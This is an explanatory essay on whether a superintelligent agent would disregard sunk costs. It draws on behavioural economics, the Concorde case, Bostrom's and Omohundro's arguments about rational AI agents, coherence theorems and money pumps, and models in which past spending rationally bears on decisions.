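# Would a superintelligence ignore sunk costs?

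## The claim and its terms

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Economists teach that sunk costs should have no bearing on what to do next, yet people often base decisions on them. The standard example comes from Richard Thaler, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how people make economic decisions. When Thaler was a graduate student in Rochester, New York, he and his friend Jeffrey had free tickets to a basketball game in Buffalo, a 75-minute drive away. They stayed at home because of a snowstorm. Jeffrey, who was not an economist, then said, "If we had paid full price for those tickets, we would have gone!" Thaler quoted the remark in his Nobel lecture.

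*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates sunk costs with a story about two men and a blizzard. One man won a football ticket from a radio station, and his friend bought one for $12 to go with him. The winner decides the game isn't worth three hours in the snow. The friend wants to drive there anyway, because he doesn't want to waste the $12. Both men face the same cold and the same game, and the $12 is gone whether or not the friend goes.

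Only the part of a cost that can't be recovered is sunk. If a neighbour would pay $5 for the ticket, the friend gives up $5 by using it, and only $7 is sunk. Fuel still in the tank isn't sunk. The same applies to time and effort. A year of training for a terrible job is wholly sunk if nothing learned there is useful elsewhere, and partly sunk if some of it is.

Thaler's explanation of the friend's behaviour draws on prospect theory, a model by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. Buying a ticket at the expected price feels like neither a gain nor a loss. If the friend then stays at home, the price feels like a loss. If the friend goes to the game, the price and the misery of the storm combine into one large loss, which hurts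 less than the two would separately.

As an invented example, suppose that the pain of losing x dollars is √x, that the storm is as unpleasant as losing $4, and that the game is worth 2 on the same scale of feeling. The man with the free ticket gets 2 − √4 = 0 by going and 0 by staying, so he doesn't mind either way. His friend, who paid $12, gets 2 − √16 = −2 by going and −√12, or about −3.5, by staying, so he goes.

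### The effect and the fallacy

The sunk cost effect is the observed tendency to persist more the more one has spent, whatever the cause and whether or not it is a mistake. The sunk cost fallacy is a mistake in reasoning in which an agent gives past spending weight of its own, even though that spending doesn't change the prospects, the agent's means, or anything the agent values. Arkes and Blumer combine the two. They introduce the effect as irrational behaviour, then define it as a greater tendency to continue after an investment, which describes conduct without specifying the reasons for it.

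Their verdict is fair for the friend with the $12 ticket, since the story gives him no other reason to go. Real ticket-holders are harder to judge. Suppose that on snowy nights people who bought their seats turn up more often than people who won them. The buyers may simply be keener on football, so that paying for a ticket is a sign of how much they expect to enjoy the game. A buyer may have spent his last $12 on the ticket and have no money left for the cinema. Another may take pride in never missing a game he has paid for, so going gives him something he values. All three would show the sunk cost effect without necessarily committing the fallacy. To establish that someone committed it, we have to know that he would have behaved differently had he spent less, with the same prospects, means and values. Experimenters try to keep these the same by varying the price at random.

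A third term, escalation of commitment, means putting more into a failing course of action that one has already chosen. It is broader than the sunk cost fallacy because it can have other causes. Gwern's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which the causes range from protecting one's image to lacking information.

### Concorde

The usual public example of the sunk cost fallacy is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and the fallacy is also called the "Concorde fallacy". Britain and France committed themselves to the project in a treaty signed in London on 29 November 1962 (UK government, *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft*, 1963). The original estimate was £70 million. By the time commercial flights began in 1976, three years late, the cost had passed £1.3 billion, according to History of Government's *Concorde's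 first British test flight 50 years on* (2019). Only British Airways and Air France had bought the aircraft by then.

In 1977 David Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, called Concorde and a British type of nuclear reactor "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, converts Henderson's estimate of their combined loss to about £33 billion at 2023 prices.

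The two governments' case differs from the ticket story in more than the amount of money, because a government is not a single person who can't bear to waste what they have spent. Gwern argues that a sunk cost for a nation is very different from a sunk cost for the politicians and officials who keep a project alive. Those people had not paid for the project themselves, and most of what they stood to gain or lose was still in the future.

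The historical record supports much of this. Treasury officials opposed Concorde from the beginning (Kelsey, *History Suggests Treasury Control is Sometimes for the Best*), so the British state included people who were ready to stop. They lost to people with other concerns. Engineers in the civil service had much influence over the advice ministers received. In the early 1970s, more than 24,000 people in Britain worked on the aircraft. Governments had let the public believe that Concorde was a great national success, and they feared a backlash if they cancelled it, especially before a general election.

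FlightGlobal reports that Harold Macmillan, the prime minister who launched the project, trusted the French so little to keep going that he insisted on a "no-cancellation" clause in the treaty. When Labour came to power in 1964 and the Treasury wanted to cancel, the clause was an obstacle. In January 1973 a minister confirmed to Parliament that the agreement had no break clause (Hansard, 1973). Leaving therefore had consequences of its own, separate from any regret over money already spent.

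Tony Benn, the minister responsible for aviation from 1967 to 1970, had mixed motives in his decisions about Concorde. He was a Bristol MP, and many of his constituents worked for the firms that built the airframe and the engines. The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* quotes a secret memorandum in which he proposed that the Cabinet pretend to be enthusiastic about the project, because open distrust would damage his dealings with his French counterpart. Yet in 1974, after rising fuel costs had driven away the last airlines with an option to buy, he helped to secure a small production run for the two national carriers, according to the London Review of Books' *Love that Bird*. An outsider could not tell from these decisions how much weight, if any, Benn gave to the money already spent.

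The governments kept Concorde going, as accounts of their stubbornness emphasize, but they also scaled it back a great deal. In 1973 Michael Heseltine, then the aerospace minister, turned down plans for a new version and a run of 100 aircraft. He wanted to scrap the project and said that building only sixteen would be a "masked cancellation", but the next government chose to build that number.

Even so, some ministers and many voters may well have hated to see the money wasted, and politicians do sometimes argue in those terms. Arkes and Blumer quote two American senators who defended an expensive canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, in 1981. One said that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, and conclude only that the two apparently thought this was the most persuasive argument. The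 senators' remarks are decent evidence about audiences, but the man with the $12 ticket is a better guide than Concorde to how a single agent reasons.

### Intelligence, goals and rationality

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Instrumental rationality is choosing means well, whatever one's ends are. Decision theorists commonly measure how good an option is by its expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

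In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as "something like instrumental rationality", meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He deliberately leaves out whether the goals are wise. He also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom illustrates how much the definition leaves out with a character borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a future Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that the man could still plan superbly and so be highly intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting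 what he will do.

With this definition in hand, the popular conclusion about sunk costs seems to need only one more step. Giving weight to money that no choice can recover looks like poor means-ends reasoning, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at means-ends reasoning, so it would ignore sunk costs. The trouble is that people who say this may be asserting any of three things:

- An ideally rational agent gives past spending no weight of its own.
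- A superintelligence would be such an agent.
- An observer would therefore never see a superintelligence persist because of what it had spent.

Each of these can be true without the next.

The claim about ideal rationality is the safest of them. Gwern doubts that sunk costs do people much harm, but he grants the claim for a simple case. An agent choosing between $10 and $6 does better by $4 if it takes the $10, whichever option it chose last time. He compares this to a valid argument in logic, where the conclusion follows if the premises hold. They may not hold in a given case, since the example assumes that there is no risk, that no consequences are delayed and that past investment hasn't changed the options.

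Even if the ideal is beyond dispute, a superintelligence might fall short of it, because an agent can far surpass every human without being perfect. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still make moves that a perfect player would avoid. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain".

He also gives a reason why some flaws might survive. If an agent's beliefs about probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little to gain from the effort of making its beliefs consistent. By the same reasoning, a slight bias towards finishing things could last if it seldom did any harm. A superintelligence is much less likely to keep a bias that regularly did it serious harm, since better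 reasoning generally helps an agent reach its goals and it would have a strong reason to correct the fault. So it is plausible to infer ideal rationality from superintelligence when the stakes are high, but the inference is weak for trivial decisions.

The claim about what an observer would see is the weakest. In a hypothetical case, an agent is building two bridges that each cost $100 million in total and will be worth $50 million when finished. It has spent $90 million on one and $10 million on the other when it learns how little they will be worth. The agent finishes the first, because spending another $10 million brings in $50 million, and abandons the second, because finishing it would cost $90 million for the same return.

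Someone who saw only the accounts would find that the agent stuck with the project on which it had spent more, and would be right to report a sunk cost effect. The agent did persist because of what it had spent, in the ordinary sense that the $90 million had bought most of a bridge. But it gave no weight to the spending itself, and would have made the same choice if a stranger had left the half-built bridges on its land.

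Past spending can also lead an agent to persist for less obvious reasons. Bostrom points out that an agent might make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal, so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. Such an agent could keep funding a venture that no longer benefits it in any other way, and an observer would struggle to tell its conduct from that of the man in the blizzard.

Whether a capable agent's past spending should affect its choices depends partly on what the past reveals about the future, what the agent values, how others respond to its dispositions, and how much it can compute.

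## Why a capable agent is expected to ignore past spending

Suppose an agent has spent S on a project and must now either quit or pay c for another attempt. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and success brings in V. Counting from the start of the project, the agent can expect to end up with:

- pV − c − S if it continues
- −S if it quits

S appears in both amounts, so it cancels when the agent compares them. The next attempt is worth making if pV is greater than c.

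If S = 100, c = 30, p = 0.2 and V = 120, the attempt costs 30 and brings in 0.2 × 120 = 24 on average, so continuing loses an average of 6. The agent ends up 106 down on average if it continues and 100 down if it quits. If it had already spent 1,000, the figures would be 1,006 and 1,000, and the gap is 6 for any value of S.

An agent can remember its losses and still decide correctly. It can include S in its calculation or leave it out, as long as it treats both options alike. Someone who thinks "if I stop now, I lose the 100" has counted the 100 as a cost of quitting but not of continuing. Continuing then appears to cost 6 and quitting 100, so continuing looks much cheaper.

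The algebra rests on four assumptions. The agent must already have updated its beliefs, so that the figure of 0.2 reflects everything it learned while spending the 100. Its utility must not depend on the past, because an agent that values finishing what it began gains something from continuing that pV − c leaves out. Calculating p and V must use no resources. Finally, nobody else may react to how the agent treats its past spending. If suppliers give better terms to a firm that never walks away, quitting has a cost that c and V don't include.

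The subtraction also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to the agent however much it has left. This is roughly true only when the stakes are small compared with the agent's wealth.

### Past spending and remaining wealth

Economists often represent an agent's caution with logarithmic utility. Doubling the agent's wealth then always adds the same amount of utility, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, and halving it always subtracts that amount. Suppose such an agent can pay 30 for an even chance of receiving 80. It would gain 10 on average, but whether it should accept depends on its wealth.

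| Wealth | If the gamble fails | If it succeeds | Average utility of paying | Utility of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 170 | 250 | 5.33 | 5.30 |
| 60 | 30 | 110 | 4.05 | 4.09 |

The agent should pay for the attempt if its wealth is above 75 and refuse if it is below. An agent that started with 200 and has spent 140 on the project has 60 left, so it should refuse an attempt that it would have paid for at the start. Its past spending has made it more cautious, which is the reverse of the sunk cost effect. It would be equally cautious if a thief had taken the 140, because its decision depends on how much it has left.

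Having less money can also make an agent more willing to gamble. Suppose an agent owes 80 tomorrow and cares only about being able to pay. With 160, it has no reason to take the losing gamble described earlier, in which 30 buys a one-in-five chance of 120. Once it has spent 100, it has 60 left and can't pay the debt. The gamble now gives it a one-in-five chance of ending with 150 and paying in full, while quitting gives it none. It is therefore right to make a bet that loses 6 on average, and it does so only because it has spent the 100. An observer would record a sunk cost effect even though the agent has made no mistake.

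A risk-averse agent's choice doesn't always depend on S. If the agent's utility from wealth w is −e^(−aw), where a is a positive number that measures its caution, then having spent S multiplies the utility of both options by the same factor, e^(aS), so the agent prefers the same option for every S. The general result therefore requires an agent to choose according to its current situation and what can happen next. Past spending can affect the choice only by having changed that situation.

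### What the habit costs

An agent with a simple form of the sunk cost fallacy values money in the ordinary way, except that it adds 0.1 × S to the value of continuing, where S is the amount already spent. With S = 100, the bonus is 10, which outweighs the expected loss of 6, so the agent pays for another attempt. If the attempt fails, S rises to 130 and the bonus to 13, which makes the agent more inclined to continue even though its prospects are the same.

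If the agent can always try again on the same terms, it keeps going until it wins. With a one-in-five chance each round, that takes five rounds on average. Five rounds cost 150 and the prize is 120, so the agent loses 30 on average, while an agent that ignored past spending would have stopped and lost nothing more. In about one case in ten, the agent is still trying after ten failures, having spent another 300 for a prize of 120.

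A contractor who knew about the habit could use it to charge more. The agent will pay up to 24 + 0.1 × S, where S is the amount already spent, for an attempt that is worth 24. That comes to almost 34 for the next attempt, about 37 for another if that one fails, and about 41 for a third if that fails too. Each failure raises the price the agent will accept by a tenth. The agent would even take a certain loss, paying almost 10 to continue a project that had no chance of success and almost 11 for the round after that.

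### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

Losses like these give an agent a reason to drop the habit. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) uses reasons of this kind to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves and to approximate rational economic behaviour.

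In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he described a self-improving system as one with formal models of its own program, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. It can monitor its own operation, reason about possible changes, and alter any part of itself.

Omohundro makes the argument most clearly in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system acts to achieve some goal, whatever that goal is. One action open to it is changing its own software, and because a good change benefits it for the rest of its existence, it has a strong reason to look for one. Omohundro then appeals to a theorem in economics. As he presents it, any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility can be exploited, meaning it can lose resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values".

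Such weaknesses are also a disadvantage in markets and natural selection, but only if a competitor is already exploiting them. A system that examines its own design can look for all its weaknesses, and Omohundro expects it to remove every one if the repair doesn't take too many resources. If it removed them all, it would behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks. The habit of adding 0.1 × S seems an obvious candidate for removal if the agent can detect it, can change it, and regards what it gives up because of the habit as a loss.

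It would be slow to detect from results alone. In the example, the agent finishes within three rounds 49 per cent of the time, and so makes a profit on those rounds. The average loss per project is 30, but the standard deviation is about 134. The average loss would be two standard errors from zero only after about eighty such projects, and many people never have that many of their own fail.

A system that could read its own decision rule wouldn't have to wait, because it would find the extra term and work out the damage. Omohundro has such a system in mind, but not every capable system need be able to read its own rule. He allows that designers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and its habits could be implicit too. A neural network, for example, has no line of code that reads "add 0.1 × S". It might still find the habit the way experimenters find it in people,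 by posing itself pairs of cases that differ only in the amount already spent and seeing whether its answers differ. A capable agent could do that quickly if it thought to check.

Once the agent has found the habit, it must be able to change it. Omohundro doubts that anyone could prevent a system from improving itself for long. If designers barred it from its own code, he suggests, it might build another agent to do the computations it couldn't do itself. A simpler remedy for sunk costs is for the agent to keep the figure for S out of the decision, as a bank might hand a bad loan to an officer who had no part in granting it.

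Some critics doubt that self-improvement would start. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, an essay on whether intelligent systems tend to become more rational, objects that Omohundro assumes an AI already rational enough to begin improving itself. Systems that only learn to reproduce labelled examples may never reach that level. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects altogether the idea that AI would seek to improve itself, though he uses "want" only as a metaphor for how such systems would act.

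Omohundro sees a danger in self-modification, because a change that subtly altered a system's goals could ruin its entire future as judged by its present goals. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. This caution applies most to sweeping redesigns. Removing past spending from a calculation drops only one term, so it is much less risky, and it makes the calculation shorter.

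The hardest condition to assess is whether the agent would count the result as a loss by its own values. If the bonus is just a bad habit in an agent that wants money, the expected 30 is clearly a loss. But if the agent values persistence for its own sake, it gave up the 30 for something it wanted, and Omohundro's argument gives it no reason to change.

Whether the agent removes the habit can also depend on when it reviews it. Suppose it does so mid-project, with 100 already spent, using its current valuations. Removing the habit would mean quitting, and with the bonus included, the next attempt seems to be worth 4 more than quitting. The agent would therefore keep the habit, at least for now. If it reviews the habit between projects, when S is zero and there is no bonus to protect, it sees only an expected loss of 30 each time a project reaches this state. So even an agent with full access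 to its own code might put off the repair until the current project was over.

Bostrom's point about flaws that nobody is likely to exploit applies less to honoring sunk costs, because this habit does harm whenever a project goes badly, even if nobody exploits it. A capable agent with many costly projects would have good reason to check itself for it, unless the habit happened to offset some other error.

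### Money pumps and coherence theorems

The step in Omohundro's argument that critics have examined most closely is the theorem. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theory of choice between lotteries, a lottery being any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. By their theorem, we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

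- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

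Philosophers use money pump arguments to connect the axioms and the theorem to exploitation, which neither mentions. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes these as arguments that an otherwise rational agent who broke some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices were coming.

The simplest case is a circular preference. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. Gustafsson argues for each of the four axioms, though the argument for Continuity does not show a sure loss.

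Writers on AI safety have often gone further and said that "coherence theorems" prove the connection. They argue that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. They say a sufficiently advanced agent wouldn't do this, so it will maximize expected utility or act as if it did.

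Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. He reviews the results that people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and a later one by the statistician Leonard Savage derive expected utility from axioms about preference and do not involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss, but they constrain only its beliefs about probability, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

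Thornley traces the error to a proof that Omohundro published in 2007. He argues that Omohundro overlooked Completeness and Continuity, and mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity.

Most of Thornley's case rests on Completeness. A person offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may not prefer either one to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates Completeness, so we can't represent it as maximizing expected utility.

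A money pump can exploit such people. Suppose one of them has the egg plus a dollar. They may trade both for a later choice between the album and the egg alone, since they don't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. They may then choose the egg alone, since they don't prefer the album to that either. They would have lost a dollar and gained nothing.

Thornley proposes a policy: never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. The person gave up the egg with the dollar, so under this policy they must now take the album. He shows that the policy protects the agent from every money pump for Completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

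Under this policy, the agent's choice depends on a sunk cost, the dollar it can't recover. Someone with the same preferences who hadn't given up a dollar could take either the album or the egg. The agent that gave up the dollar has to take the album, or else the dollar was wasted. The friend with the $12 football ticket also chooses based on past spending, but he goes against his own preference, since he would rather be at home if not for the ticket. Thornley's agent considers the past only when it has no preference between the options, and in doing so it avoids a sure loss. An agent with preferential gaps therefore has at least one sound way to take account of what it has already given up.

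Some replies to Thornley concern his title. One commenter offered a short theorem. If an agent always names the amount it would pay to move from one possible world to another, and no round trip makes it lose money overall, then its preferences can't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that expected utility requires full transitivity, which is a stronger condition than having no circles.

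The commenter agreed that he had assumed completeness by having the agent always name a price. By the end the two agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had merely left out an assumption, as people usually do when they state a theorem in plain English.

Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* found Completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacked it and didn't seem very dumb. One possible candidate is a system that learned to imitate human preferences, since it might also copy the gaps in them. Another is a system trained to fall back on a default whenever it met something unfamiliar. It is not clear whether such systems could perform as well as those without gaps in their preferences.

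In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the more modest view that the arguments describe a pressure on agents and don't prove where every agent must end up. This view holds up fairly well against Thornley's criticism, because a pressure can be real even if an agent has several ways of yielding to it.

Money pump arguments face a deeper difficulty over sunk costs, which concerns memory. The forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points to a premise called decision-tree separability, which holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on the branches it has left behind. Without this premise, someone with circular preferences could avoid the pump by looking ahead to the final outcome, settling on a plan and sticking to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson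 devotes a chapter to arguing against it.

But decision-tree separability is nearly the same as the principle that sunk costs don't matter, so an argument that assumes it can't prove to someone who doubts it that a rational agent ignores the past. Money pump arguments can show that an agent which already disregards lost options should have orderly preferences. The case against honoring sunk costs has to rest on something else, most plainly the losses that doing so causes.

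The four axioms also don't rule the habit out. The agent that adds 0.1 × S can satisfy all of them at every moment, but its preferences change as it spends money. At the start, when S is zero, it wants to stop if the project reaches the point where another attempt loses 6 on average, but once it gets there with 100 spent, it wants to go on.

A dealer could profit from the change. At the start, he charges the agent 1 for a contract that forbids any further attempt at that point. When that point arrives, he charges another 1 to cancel it. The agent is then 2 poorer and free to do what it could have done without him. An agent with foresight wouldn't buy a contract that it expected to cancel, but it would still lose the 30.

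Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the core requirements of decision theory are not requirements of instrumental rationality in general. They can be justified instrumentally only for an agent that wants its choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. On this view, an agent whose preferences are coherent at any one time, but that doesn't care about stability, could change its mind with every payment without making a mistake in choosing means. Most agents with long projects would have reason to care about stability, though, since an agent whose later choices undo its earlier plans will get less of nearly anything that takes time.

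### Rationality as a means

Another objection to Omohundro is that an agent may not value being more rational. Many people don't seem to. They rarely work on their reasoning, they give up mental sharpness for pleasures such as drink, and some have distrusted cleverness on principle. The Puritan preacher John Cotton thought that the more learned and witty people were, the fitter they were to act for Satan. If minds as capable as ours can be indifferent or hostile to their own rationality, an artificial mind might be too.

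Omohundro claims only that better reasoning, like money, is useful for nearly any goal. He doesn't need the agent to value rationality for its own sake. Someone who gives up a clear head for an evening's pleasure is trading a means for an end, just like someone who spends their savings on a wedding. Neither choice shows that the means is useless. Cotton also treated learning as a means when he warned that it could make people more useful to Satan.

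This answer deals with the examples, but it also limits what Omohundro can conclude. If rationality is only a means, an agent will improve its reasoning only when that serves its goals better than spending the time and computing power elsewhere. In his Stanford talk, Omohundro accepts that thinking uses resources and that at some point acting is worth more than further thinking.

An agent might also have reasons to avoid becoming a strict maximizer of expected utility. It would have to put everything it cares about into a single function. If it left something out, its future self might sacrifice that thing for a trivial gain. An agent that didn't fully understand its own values could sensibly refuse that risk.

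Such a refusal needn't extend to sunk costs. To stop adding 0.1 × S, the agent only has to notice that it is paying 30 for a chance worth 24, and that nothing else it wants makes up the difference. It can do this without writing down a complete utility function, filling the gaps in its preferences or accepting decision-tree separability as a general principle.

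## When past spending is evidence about the future

An agent that pays 30 for a one-in-five chance of 120 learns nothing from failing if the chance is one in five every time. After ten failures, the next attempt is no better or worse than the first. Few real projects are like this. A programmer who has spent a month looking for a bug has ruled out some of the places it could be. A chemist whose first fifty compounds had no effect has reason to doubt the next fifty.

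McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that in many situations it is rational to let sunk costs influence a decision, for reasons of information, reputation, or limited money and time. Their argument about information depends on the hazard rate, the chance that a project succeeds at its next stage given that it hasn't succeeded yet. In a 2007 version of the paper, which Gwern quotes, they call a constant hazard rate a "rather special case" and say it is the only one in which the size of a past investment can't affect a firm's rational decision.

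Past spending still cancels out when the agent compares continuing with quitting, but the chance of success now depends on how many attempts have failed.

### When failure brings success closer

A document worth 120 to its owner is in one of ten locked drawers, all equally likely, and a locksmith charges 30 to open each drawer. Finding the document takes 5.5 drawers on average, which costs 165, so a full search is worth 120 − 165 = −45. Opening only one drawer loses 18 on average, and every other plan to stop partway also loses money, so the owner shouldn't start.

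After four empty drawers, the document must be in one of the other six. Finding it will take 3.5 more drawers on average, at a cost of 105, so continuing the search is worth +15, even though the search wasn't worth starting.

By then the owner has spent 120, as much as the document is worth, and is certain to lose money overall. Carrying on would still reduce the loss from 120 to 105 on average, though an onlooker might well call it throwing good money after bad.

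The owner could easily get this wrong by looking only at the next drawer. Searching it costs 30 and has a one-in-six chance of finding the document, so on its own it returns 20 on average, for a loss of 10. But if it is empty, only five drawers remain, and searching those is worth 30 on average after costs. The five-in-six chance of reaching that point adds 25, which more than covers the loss. Comparing one attempt's cost with its average return works only if a failure doesn't improve the prospects of later attempts.

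A sensible owner may have opened four drawers because the locksmith originally charged 20, which made the search worth +10. If the locksmith raises the price to 30 after one drawer, the owner should stop, since the rest of the search is now worth −30, but if the rise comes after four drawers, the owner should go on. Two equally rational owners would therefore respond to the same price rise in opposite ways, and the one who had spent more would continue.

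Suppose someone is looking for an item in one of ten locked drawers and pays a locksmith to open them one at a time. If the first four are empty, the item is more likely to be in each of the remaining six, and this justifies continuing. The money already spent doesn't, since the same six drawers would remain if the locksmith had charged 200 for each of the four. The amount spent is a rough record of how many attempts have failed, but an agent that already knows that number doesn't need it.

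Waiting for a bus can work the same way. In a passage Gwern quotes, Arkes and Blumer accept that someone who keeps waiting may be perfectly rational, because the wait makes it more likely that the bus will come soon. They deny that this explains their other cases. People with theatre tickets, for instance, aren't making a series of small payments in the hope that one will bring success.

### When failure is a warning

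A project might be either impossible or have a 1 in 2 chance of success at every attempt, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Three failures in a row are certain if the project is impossible and have a 1 in 8 chance if it is possible. After three failures, the project is therefore eight times as likely to be impossible as possible. That leaves a 1 in 9 chance that it is possible, and a 1 in 18 chance that the next attempt succeeds.

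| Failures so far | Drawers: chance the next one succeeds | Drawers: value of searching to the end | Doubtful project: chance it is possible | Doubtful project: chance the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | −45 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 9 | −30 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | −15 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 7 | 0 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 18 |
| 4 | 1 in 6 | +15 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 34 |

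If success is worth 120 and each attempt costs 10, the first attempt brings in 30 on average, the second 20 and the third 12. The return falls because each failed attempt the agent pays for is evidence that the next is less likely to succeed. A fourth would bring in less than 7, so the agent should stop after three failures.

McAfee and colleagues suggest that cancer research and oil exploration may be like this. A dry well may mean that the ground nearby is dry too, since the rocks are similar. In 1990 Garland, Sandefur and Rogers asked petroleum geologists whether they would continue exploring after one to four dry wells, and the geologists were less willing the more wells had been dry. McAfee and colleagues think a falling hazard rate may partly explain this. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) cites the same survey as an example of sunk costs making people too ready to quit. The geologists'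 answers fit both explanations, because each dry well cost money and was also evidence that the next one might be dry.

It can be hard to know whether a failure is encouraging or discouraging. McAfee and colleagues praise Columbus for sailing on after weeks at sea without reaching India. If he was right about the size of the ocean, each day without land brought him closer to it. But he was wrong about the size, and each of those days was also evidence of that.

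A single project can also go from one pattern to the other. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a bus driver is ill and the bus won't come. Otherwise, the bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten minutes. At first, the chance that it will come within the next minute is 9 per cent. After nine minutes the chance is 47 per cent, and after ten it is zero. A rational passenger might grow steadily more determined to wait, then leave as soon as the ten minutes are up.

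The forum post *Visions and Mirages* describes a hypothetical project that could trap an agent that ignores its past effort. At each step, the agent discovers another step it hadn't expected. It has already put in twice the effort it would originally have agreed to, and it has as much work ahead as when it began. Since the remaining work never looks any greater, the agent never seems to have a reason to stop.

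A superintelligence that ignores sunk costs can still learn from a project's overruns, because they are evidence about how well it forecasts. Suppose it is initially 80 per cent confident that its forecasting method is sound, where a sound method misses one time in ten and an unsound one nine times in ten. If its first two forecasts miss, its confidence should fall to about 5 per cent, and it should stop trusting its latest estimate of the remaining work.

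### Large losses and small budgets

McAfee and colleagues also argue that a large loss can make a project more attractive, because the loss may show that returns vary widely. An agent that can wait before committing gains from good results and can avoid many of the bad ones. Economists call this benefit option value, and it tends to rise as returns become more variable.

For example, suppose a company must run a new power plant for a year, whatever happens to prices. It can then close the plant for good, or pay 20 to keep it ready for one more year and run it only if prices turn out well. The market may be calm or volatile. Running the plant for a year makes or loses 10 in a calm market and 100 in a volatile one, with gains and losses equally likely in both.

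If the company loses 10 in the first year, it learns that the market is calm. Keeping the plant ready would then bring in 10 half the time, or 5 on average. That is less than the 20 it costs, so the company should close the plant. If the company loses 100, it learns that the market is volatile. Keeping the plant ready would then bring in 50 on average, which justifies the cost.

The example favours persistence because it assumes the chance of a good year is always one half. In practice, a terrible year may also suggest that good years are rare. If the chance of a good year is below one in five, the company should close the plant even in the volatile market.

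McAfee and colleagues apply the argument to American nuclear power. In the 1970s and 1980s, regulators refused to let many utilities recover even part of their spending on nuclear construction, because they judged that the utilities had mismanaged the projects. De Bondt and Makhija (1988) treated these findings as evidence of throwing good money after bad. McAfee and colleagues reply that energy prices varied a great deal and that restarting a closed reactor is extremely expensive, so the option of keeping one may have been valuable. Managers could defend their decisions on these grounds, but this isn't evidence that they reasoned this way, and the regulators who reviewed the projects had found mismanagement.

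Past spending also limits which other projects an agent can afford. Suppose a firm has 100 and begins a project that will use all of it. Then a better project appears that costs 60. The firm can switch if it has spent 30, but not if it has spent 60, because it has only 40 left. Borrowing would solve the problem, but McAfee and colleagues point out that firms pay for only a small fraction of their investment with loans. Time has a similar effect, since an agent near the end of its working life has fewer years to benefit from starting something new.

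### Spending as a record of forgotten reasons

Baliga and Ely, two economists at Northwestern University, offer a different explanation. People and organizations often remember what a project cost after they have forgotten why they began it. A developer building a block of flats has receipts for the work so far, but may keep the expected returns only in his head. If he forgets them but remembers paying a lot to start, he can infer that he expected a lot in return.

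In their model, an investor first learns what a project would be worth and what it would cost to start. If the investor starts it, they later learn what it would cost to finish. An investor who remembers the project's value should finish whenever that value exceeds the remaining cost, regardless of the starting cost. An investor who remembers only the starting cost has to estimate the value from that cost.

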